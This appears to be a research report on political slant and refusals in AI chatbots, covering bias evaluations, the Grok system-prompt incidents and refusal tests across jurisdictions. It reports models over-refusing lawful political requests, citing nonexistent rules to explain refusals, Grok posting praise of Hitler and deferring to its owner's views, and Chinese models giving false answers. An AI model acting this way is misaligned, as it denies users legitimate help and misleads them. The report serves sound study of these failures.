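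Some slant is visible only when two answers are compared. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, give the example of GPT-5.5's criticisms of two religions. The answer about Christianity listed ten kinds of harm and blamed the religion and its institutions. The answer about Islam began by declining to write a "blanket attack", then offered a shorter critique aimed mainly at extremist movements and particular interpretations. Either answer might seem reasonable on its own. The order of facts can also create slant. Saying that a speech was well received but contained controversial claims leaves a worse impression than giving the same two facts in reverse order.

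### What readers perceive

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI had the second strongest, although xAI promotes them as unbiased.

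One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw this as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and trusted them more. Hall accepts that readers' perceptions are an imperfect measure, because an accurate answer can look slanted and a false one can look neutral.

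In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) grouped readers by their position on each issue instead of by party, since many people hold both liberal and conservative views. They chose 20 disputes about values, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 prompts from Reddit posts. Each of 7,434 Americans rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

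| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to take the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, told to take the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The default answers from four of the five models were more popular with liberals than with conservatives. Grok's average was almost even, partly because its answers were more popular with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, but with conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes. The answers that gave both sides were more popular than Grok's with both groups. Approval of these answers was less than 10% lower than people's approval of answers on their own side, though it was 26% lower among conservatives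 on abortion. Some people object to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote that "there are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades every answer for five forms of bias on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

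OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias, but that total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one answer in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. The test also grades each answer separately, so it can miss unequal treatment like that which GPT-5.5 gave the two religions.

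Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair approach a topic from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

A Claude model graded other Claude models, but this probably had little effect on the result, since GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 92% of a sample. A bigger concern is that Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, because Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably change the scores. Two equally one-sided essays would pass, so a high score doesn't mean that a model gives both sides in each answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet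 4.5 in 35%.

### An outside test of newer models

Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' evaluations as proprietary and opaque. That is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, used those prompts with a different judge to test models current in spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%.

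The results for Google and OpenAI are close to those of 2025, but Grok's score is far lower. The newer Grok may be less even-handed, or the change of judge and set-up may explain some of the drop. Repeating the test on the old Grok under the new conditions would distinguish between these explanations.

Phan and colleagues also built a stricter test from 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of US politics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to argue for and against each subject. One score measured whether the model used similar rhetoric for both members of a pair, and it ranged from 25% for Grok 4.3 to 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The other measured how helpful the model's answers were, and it ranged from 64% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

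The second score is called "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is an average over single answers, so a model that helps one side fully and the other only partly can score the same as one that helps both equally. The score does keep a model from doing well by hedging everything. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's own instructions on even-handedness, their rhetoric became more consistent and their helpfulness fell by about as much.

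### Where the slant comes from

The text a model learns from can change its politics, as the experiment with Chinese state news showed. Post-training can change them too. Phan and colleagues cite research by David Rozado in which a small amount of fine-tuning moved models to whatever political position he chose. They also cite a study in which 18 models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, more strongly after post-training. This fits the OpinionQA results for OpenAI's early models.

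None of this shows that developers wanted a left-leaning model. Their human judges may lean left, but companies publish too little about the judges for anyone to check. The lean may also be a side effect of training for something else. Phan and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be truthful also moved them to the left. If truthfulness training is a common cause, removing the lean could make models less accurate on some questions. But it would not easily explain the lean that Stray and colleagues found, because the disputes they chose were about values.

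*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) examined whether models' output reflects their developers' views. The researchers asked models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then compared the moral judgements in the descriptions. These judgements differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. American models also differed from each other on progressive values, in ways that matched popular beliefs about their makers.

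The title suggests that developers pass on their own views, but a company's location also affects its training text, its judges and the laws it must obey. Differences between American companies are better evidence that developers pass on their views, because those companies work under similar laws and probably use much of the same text. Even so, they may have chosen different data or aimed at different customers.

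Some of a model's measured slant comes from the test itself, especially if the test forces a choice. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the language of the questions was one of the largest influences on a model's measured position. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), five models stayed on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, but some moved much further than others when the language changed. Törnberg and Schimmel showed that models' answers also change depending on who seems to be asking.

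### Grok and the system prompt

A developer can change a model's slant most quickly through the system prompt, because new instructions take effect without retraining. The best-known cases involve xAI's Grok, which replies to posts on Musk's social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor the bot around the clock.

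In early July, Grok's published prompt included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in several posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed that instruction. Four days later, it apologised and blamed an update that had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These were not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI said that Grok had picked up extremist views from users' posts and that the underlying model was not at fault.

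The two incidents show different risks. In May, according to xAI, one person's instruction put a particular political claim into Grok's replies. In July, general instructions about tone had results that xAI says it did not intend. Publishing the prompt helped outsiders spot the July wording but did not prevent the posts.

Grok 4, released the same week, showed that a model can take on its owner's politics without being instructed to. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it should agree with the company, and changed the prompt again.

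Later tests of Grok's politics have produced different results. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some evaluations that place it with the left-leaning majority and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. The evaluations used different versions and methods, so these findings may all be correct.

### The written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In 2025, OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, contained a principle called "Seek the truth together". Under this principle, OpenAI wanted its models to be objective by default and to avoid steering users with an agenda, though users could still ask for a one-sided argument.

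In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None is specifically about politics, but honesty and human agency have clear consequences for it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage that warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose".

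Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Mowshowitz sees this emphasis on character as the main contrast with OpenAI, which sets rules for how its models act. On politics, the two companies want much the same behaviour. Under the constitution, Claude should be even-handed by default, stay accurate on sensitive topics and avoid volunteering political opinions. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults.

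In its 2025 account of its political testing, Anthropic says Claude should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. It should give several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Anthropic also trained Claude on written character traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal.

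These aims can conflict. Another trait is that Claude does not write rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", yet Anthropic's test includes requests for persuasive political essays and counts a refusal against the model. The word "unduly" allows for some persuasive essays, but Claude has to decide which ones go too far. If it applies a different standard to each political side, the trait becomes a source of slant.

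### What a neutral answer would be

The companies' rules combine several ideas of neutrality. These ideas often lead to the same response in disputes about values but to different responses on matters of fact. Stray and colleagues contrast the question of whether climate change is occurring with the question of whether to tax carbon. The first has a settled answer, while the second depends partly on how people weigh costs today against later harm and on how much they want governments to intervene.

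| Idea of neutrality | Is climate change occurring? | Should there be a carbon tax? |
|---|---|---|
| State no opinion | Safe only if the model doesn't treat the fact as an opinion | The model explains the dispute and takes no side |
| Help each side equally | Two equally persuasive essays, one of them false | Two equally good essays |
| Balance the views | Equal space misleads readers about the evidence | Readers get the best case for each side |
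| Be accurate, whichever side it favours | Yes | Accuracy settles the factual parts but not the choice |

Accuracy is the best rule for a factual question, even if the answer pleases one party more than the other. It is not enough for a policy question such as whether to tax carbon, because a model could select only true facts that support one side. On such questions, the model should help equally well with either side when a user asks for an argument, and present a balance of views when the user is still deciding.

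Many political questions involve disputes about both facts and values. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a question of fact, but someone can oppose executions even if they deter it. A model can separate the two and report how strong the factual evidence is, but someone still has to decide which facts are settled. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* uses a standard for neutral articles that bars writers from stating "seriously contested assertions" as facts. The standard doesn't specify whether a claim is seriously contested when politicians dispute it but experts don't.

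Stray and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't require the developer to judge the arguments. They start with the answers on which no other answer could gain approval from one side without losing some from the other. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores, the neutral answer is the one in that group with the smallest gap:

gap = |s₁ − s₂|

In the averages above, Grok's default answer has as small a gap as the answer giving both sides, but it fails the first condition because the answer giving both sides is more popular with everyone. The first condition therefore rules out a model that achieves balance by displeasing both sides equally. The answer giving both sides came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues.

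In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray and colleagues call equal approval from both sides an "essential democratic default" where nobody has more specific knowledge. That condition matters because people who reject a settled fact would probably disapprove of a plain statement of it, and a vaguer answer might win more equal approval. Stray and colleagues suspect that scrutiny from both sides would encourage accuracy, but they tested only disputes about values. Their rule also gives both sides the same weight regardless of size, though they note that a developer could make approval proportional to each side's share of the public.

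### Whether neutrality is possible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that no model can be truly neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. Every answer has to leave some things out and give others priority. Declining to take a side does not avoid the problem, since, as Harrison reports, a cautious answer can favour the status quo. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that political bias cannot be well defined because political neutrality is not.

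The argument that political neutrality is impossible is strong against any claim that a model has no slant, but weaker against comparisons. A reader can see that GPT-5.5 treated two religions differently without knowing what a perfectly neutral answer would say. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* accepts this point. It draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight ways to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, some to all of one system's answers, and some to the whole range of models that people use.

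Phan and colleagues show that training can improve consistency across a system's answers. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, the model earned:

reward = balance × helpfulness

The two scores are multiplied, so a useless answer earns nothing, however balanced it is. Answers to the other prompts earned reward for helpfulness alone. The model's score for consistent rhetoric rose from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness score rose from 52% to 95%. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading model tested. Its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%.

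The researchers defined balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, both written by Gemini 3.1 Pro for each topic. They rewarded the model most for answers at that midpoint. If Gemini wrote a mild version of one side and an extreme version of the other, the midpoint would move towards the extreme. The researchers acknowledge that even a true midpoint may not match what most people think. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that discusses an issue before making recommendations.

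Another approach is to accept that individual models will lean politically and offer people a choice of models. Hall sees some appeal in this because no single company would dictate values to everyone, but he worries that people would choose models that only confirm what they already believe. The choice is also of little use to people who don't know which way each model leans, and the tests of Grok show how quickly a published label of a model's slant could go out of date.

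## Refusals and usage policies

A model can avoid giving a slanted answer by declining to answer, but its refusals may be slanted too. When it writes flyers against some leaders and refuses to write them against others, only some users get help with lawful political speech. Outsiders can measure such a pattern fairly easily, but finding its cause is much harder.

### How a refusal comes about

Models learn most refusals from training examples. During post-training, the developer shows the model requests it should decline, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, and rewards it for declining similar ones. The model has to generalise from these examples to requests that nobody anticipated. If it generalises too far, it also declines harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, which is known as over-refusal.

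A company's usage policy sets out what customers may not do with its model, and can guide the choice of training examples. The Oversight Board points out that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local laws. A developer that trained a model on such a rule without specifying which country's law applies might teach it to follow Thai law in Australia, though there is no direct evidence that any company has done this. Calvet-Bademunt adds in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (2026) that many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide.

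A system prompt can also cause refusals. A bank may tell its customer-service chatbot to discuss only banking, and the chatbot will then decline a request for a poem that the same model would write elsewhere.

A filter separate from the model may block the request before the model processes it, or block the answer afterwards. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe an example from Ernie Bot, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu. Some prompts produced a suggestion to change the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history.

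### Why a stated reason proves little

A model explains a refusal the same way it writes any other text, by predicting plausible words. It cannot look up which training examples made it refuse, so it may cite a rule that does not exist. In the flyer test, for example, Claude cited a policy against criticising any political leader but did not apply it to Donald Trump.

A model's explanation for a refusal can also be plausible without being the cause. A refusal from Gemini 3 Pro stated that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to a monarch. The model may have learned to avoid whatever such laws forbid, or it may have learned to avoid Thai politics for some other reason and then cited the law as a plausible justification. The reasoning that some models write before they answer is no more reliable as an explanation. Researchers learn more about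 the cause by changing one feature of the request and checking whether the model still refuses.

### The Oversight Board's test

The flyers were part of a larger experiment in March 2026, in which the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. Two were for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The last two were for an argument justifying violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

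The Board chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). Each jurisdiction had four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution such as the ruling party, and the government in general. With five repetitions, this made 14,000 requests, of which 476 failed for technical reasons.

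Software sorted the remaining 13,524 answers into refusals and fulfilled requests, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390. The Board counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal because the model had avoided the task.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive jurisdiction as for a permissive one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

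The average hides large differences between models. The table gives the Board's figures for eight of them, each based on up to 200 requests.

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
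| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but treated the two groups alike. Claude Opus 4 refused often even where criticism is legal, declining 47.5% of requests about Chile, Japan, Britain and the United States. Most models that refused anything refused flyers more often than limericks, perhaps because people use flyers to organise protests.

A company's general policies can't be the whole explanation, since both Gemini models come from Google and only one had the gap. Speech laws don't explain everything either. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, even though Turkey punishes such criticism. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which protects such criticism, but only 7.5% of those about the other permissive countries. The models may be reacting to how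 often their training text treats a subject as dangerous or delicate, which only partly overlaps with what the law restricts.

The Board suspects that training data cause some of the weaker differences and post-training causes the more consistent ones. Suzor, writing as a Board member in *An Export We Don't Want*, adds that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

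### Opinions and violence

The models refused 41% of the requests for opinions, whether the jurisdiction was permissive or restrictive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash refused especially often, while Grok, Llama and both DeepSeek models almost always gave an opinion. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every critical flyer but usually declined to give an opinion of the target, so a single refusal rate would misrepresent its behavior.

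When the models did answer, they were more likely to support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. These answers seem contradictory unless the models were taking danger into account. Of 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% came with reasoning that mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of 145 such answers for permissive jurisdictions. The Board had asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest, and a government that jails protesters gives people a reason to stay home as well as a reason to object. A user who sees only a "no" can't tell which of these reasons the model considered.

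DeepSeek's answers about China are harder to explain by the risks that protesters face. All 60 of the opinions DeepSeek-V3 gave about China's authorities were favourable, as were 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56. Protesters face risks in Turkey too, but R1 was favourable to Turkey's authorities only 2% of the time.

Models refused requests involving violence most often, at 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Flash, however, wrote 46% of the requested arguments for violence against an authority, drawing on ideas such as just war and the right to revolution. Grok 4 Fast wrote 35% of the violent limericks. It was also the only model with a clear gap between the two types of jurisdiction on these requests, refusing 89% of those about restrictive jurisdictions and 61% of those about permissive ones.

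### Limits of the test, and the companies' silence

All the prompts were in English, and seven templates can't represent everything people ask about politics. The Board accessed the models through developer interfaces, with the optional filters switched off. People using a consumer chatbot might see more refusals, or different ones. Because every request came from Australia, the results don't show what a user in Thailand or China would receive. The Board chose its ten jurisdictions deliberately, so the 14% and 34% are not estimates for the world's free and unfree countries.

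The model names can also be confusing, because the Board uses "Claude Sonnet 4" for a version that Anthropic calls Sonnet 4.5. In *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) contrasts the Board's findings with that model's high score on Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness. Both results can be right, because a model can treat the two sides of a political dispute equally and still treat Trump and Xi Jinping differently.

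Meta funds the Board through a trust that it does not control. The test included Meta's model Llama, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research, and Llama's results were poor enough that favouritism seems unlikely. The Board may have a different interest in the findings. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the Board wants to extend its work to other companies, but that none has publicly shown interest and the Board has no formal way to influence their policies.

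Meta declined Osmonbekov's request for comment on the study, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) also reports that several AI companies did not immediately reply to questions. Only the companies could check whether their training examples or grading instructions mention foreign speech laws.

### Chinese models and Chinese rules

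For Chinese models, an obvious possible cause is regulation. Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent prohibited content. Pan and Xu tested whether these rules could explain how Chinese models answer political questions. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). The questions covered censored protests, human rights cases and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. In most cases, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

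When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also generally gave shorter answers, even excluding refusals.

Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan, which refused most often, had one of the lower rates of inaccurate answers, at 8%. Counting only refusals would understate how much information DeepSeek withheld or distorted.

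Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training data could explain the gap without any pressure on the companies. Censorship has removed much political writing from the Chinese web, so a model trained on it might learn less about politics. In that case, the models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

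The researchers also looked at 30 questions on less sensitive subjects, which Chinese censors allow people to discuss. The gap shrank considerably on these questions, but it should have remained if the Chinese models were generally weaker or their developers were serving different customers. A third clue is that ChatGLM, whose developer released the tested version before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least of the four. However, ChatGLM came out of academic research, which might also explain why it refused less.

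These comparisons make a general weakness in the models an unlikely explanation, but they do not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of training data. Censors remove text about sensitive subjects in particular, so missing data would also produce a larger gap on those subjects. Asking in English does not fully solve the problem, because a model can use what it learned in Chinese to answer in English. Pan and Xu also counted phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals, though these could reflect either ignorance or caution. They say that the study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

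Research on DeepSeek provides more direct evidence that the company built restrictions into its model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek-R1 avoided political questions in several languages, as did smaller models trained on its answers. A filter on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused this, because the filter would not carry over to models trained on R1's answers. The behaviour more likely comes from R1's training, though it is unclear how much came from the data and how much from deliberate post-training.

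The restrictions can also affect questions that seem unrelated to politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall. They suspect the cause was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

American models aren't subject to any such law, yet in the Board's test some had gaps as large as DeepSeek's. Chinese regulation may explain much of what Chinese models refuse, but it can't directly explain why Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 refused requests for flyers about Xi.

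### Fewer refusals, vague policies

Refusals on controversial subjects have become less common since early 2024. In February 2024, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* reported the first tests that the think tank The Future of Free Speech had run on leading chatbots. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts and, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt note, would often argue for one side of a dispute but not the other. The think tank called this evidence anecdotal. An update in April 2025 found that some models had become more open.

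For its October report, The Future of Free Speech (2025) sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models. It asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 of the prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. Subjects included transgender athletes, reparations for slavery, the origins of COVID-19 and the status of Taiwan. The table shows the share of prompts each model accepted and the score out of 16 for its developer's terms and usage policies.

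| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Policy points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11 |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | 3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 75% | 40% | 53% | 2 |

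In February 2024, Anthropic's model had accepted 36% of the prompts and written none of the Facebook posts, while Google's had accepted 46% of the prompts and OpenAI's 71%. The think tank used more prompts in 2025, so part of the change may come from the different prompts. But the companies also report trying to reduce refusals. Meta says Llama 4 refuses under 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. OpenAI has introduced a training method that rewards a safe, partial answer over a flat refusal.

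Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen3, refused to explain the arguments for a position, and only on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs. Apart from Grok 4, which accepted everything, the American models were more cautious about writing posts than explaining arguments, just as most of the Board's models were more cautious about flyers than limericks. This suggests that developers, or the people who judge answers for them, worry more about text that someone could publish to persuade others.

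Progress on familiar controversies doesn't guarantee equal treatment elsewhere. Llama 4 accepted 95% of the think tank's prompts, but the Board later found that Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests for criticism of restrictive governments. The think tank tested only in English and submitted each prompt once, so small differences between models in the table may be due to chance.

In the summary of its October report, The Future of Free Speech calls outright refusals "rare", which seems too generous when GPT-5 declined a fifth of the prompts and Claude more than a quarter. Those figures are higher partly because the prompt test also counted answers that contradicted the request, such as a post arguing the opposite of what the user wanted. The organization describes the evidence for this kind of evasion as "modest" in the summary but calls the evasion common in its press release.

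The policy points come from a questionnaire about the companies' written rules, mainly on hate speech and disinformation. Using a test from human rights law, the think tank asked whether each rule was clear, stated a legitimate aim and restricted no more than necessary. No company fully passed. Google bans "hatred or hate speech" without listing the groups it protects. DeepSeek bans content that is "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba ban misinformation or disinformation without defining it, while Anthropic gives a detailed list. A user reading the vaguer rules could not predict which requests they forbid.

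The policy scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves. Anthropic had the second-highest score and the second-lowest acceptance rate, while Meta scored only 3 points and its model accepted nearly everything. Outsiders don't know how any of the companies turn written rules into training, so a company may have a vague policy but train its model to be permissive, or have a careful policy and train its model to be cautious.

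Grok 4 came first in the think tank's overall ranking, with 65% of the available points. xAI was the only company with no rules on hate speech or disinformation, so it lost no points for vague rules. Grok had praised Hitler on X only weeks before the test, but the ranking measures openness and does not subtract points for harm.

### Who is asking

Refusals can also depend on what a model infers about the user. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 short biographies of invented users before making requests. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the user was young, female or Asian American. It also tended to refuse to argue for political positions that the user would probably dislike. Even support for a particular American football team affected its refusals, apparently because the model inferred the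 fan's politics.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the newer evidence is less direct. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adapt to the apparent asker, but they studied poll answers, not refusals. The iPhone PIN example from Mire and colleagues does involve a refusal that depended on dialect, but it comes from a reward model, not a chatbot. The Board's study can't show whether refusals depend on who is asking, because its prompts gave no information about the user.

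If models still refuse some users more than others, an average refusal rate could hide the difference. A test that always presents the same anonymous user could show that a model treats different subjects evenly, but it would not detect differences between users.

### The case for refusing, and its cost

Models should refuse some requests. A model can write hundreds of threats against a neighbour, or calls to attack a mosque, in the time a person takes to write one. The Future of Free Speech accepts that companies need safeguards against incitement and crime. The Oversight Board has told Meta to remove posts that incite violence but leave up harsh criticism of governments. However, a model that refuses every request about violence will also refuse ordinary university work, such as an essay on when philosophers have thought it right to kill a tyrant.

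A flyer criticising a head of state is neither incitement nor harassment. The best reason to refuse to write it is that a user in a country such as Thailand could be punished for it, and the model usually can't verify where the user is. Even an exile in Australia may have relatives at home whom the government could punish. But a model could warn of these dangers and still write the flyer, which would inform users who didn't know the risk without denying help to those who had already accepted it. A refusal protects users more than a warning only if they then give up the idea.

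Developers may also fear that people will use a model to flood social media with political posts. The fear is reasonable, but refusing to write a single post for one user is a blunt response to it. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt point out that a chatbot's answer initially reaches only the person who asked, so wide distribution should be less of a concern than on social media. Yet they found that AI companies' hate speech rules seemed stricter than those of social networks.

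The share of refusals that block lawful speech depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests for political material are harmful, and a model refuses 90% of those and 5% of the lawful ones. It refuses 90 harmful requests and 495 lawful ones, so about 85% of its refusals are mistakes. A developer might still accept that ratio for requests about bomb-making, where one success could kill many people. It is much harder to justify for protest flyers, where the harm is smaller and the user can write the text without help.

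When a government forbids some speech, a company can limit the effect to that country. Social media companies sometimes block a post only where it is illegal. A filter on a generative model could work the same way, but a refusal the model learned in training applies to everyone who uses it.

The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or a government request has influenced a refusal, and to specify which one. The model can't reliably provide that notice, because its explanations may be invented. A filter can record the rule that triggered it, but a refusal learned in training may have no single rule to report, and the developer would have to test the model to find out what it had learned.

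## What users receive and how it changes what they say

Slanted answers and needless refusals do more harm when many people rely on models and few check the answers. They can also affect people who never use a model, if its users repeat its answers or use its suggestions in their own writing.

### How many people use AI for news

The main international figures come from *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), part of a survey of 48 countries and territories by the Reuters Institute at Oxford University. The institute also ran a smaller survey on AI, which Simon (2026) summarises in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. The figures for the United States come from the Pew Research Center. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) covers news, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) covers search.

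| Use of AI | People surveyed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for news, weekly | All markets | 10% | Reuters Institute |
| Chatbot for news, weekly | Youngest age group | 17% | Reuters Institute |
| Chatbot for news, weekly | Oldest age group | 5% | Reuters Institute |
| AI for getting information, weekly | Several countries | 38% | Simon |
| AI answers in search results, weekly | Several countries | 57% | Simon |
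| Chatbot for news, at least sometimes | United States | 15% | Haner |
| AI summaries in search results, at least sometimes | United States | 77% | Eddy |

Weekly use of generative AI for news is 14% in South Korea, 12% in Greece and 4% in Britain, the lowest of any market, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Use for information in general, which was 11% in 2024, has grown much faster than use for news.

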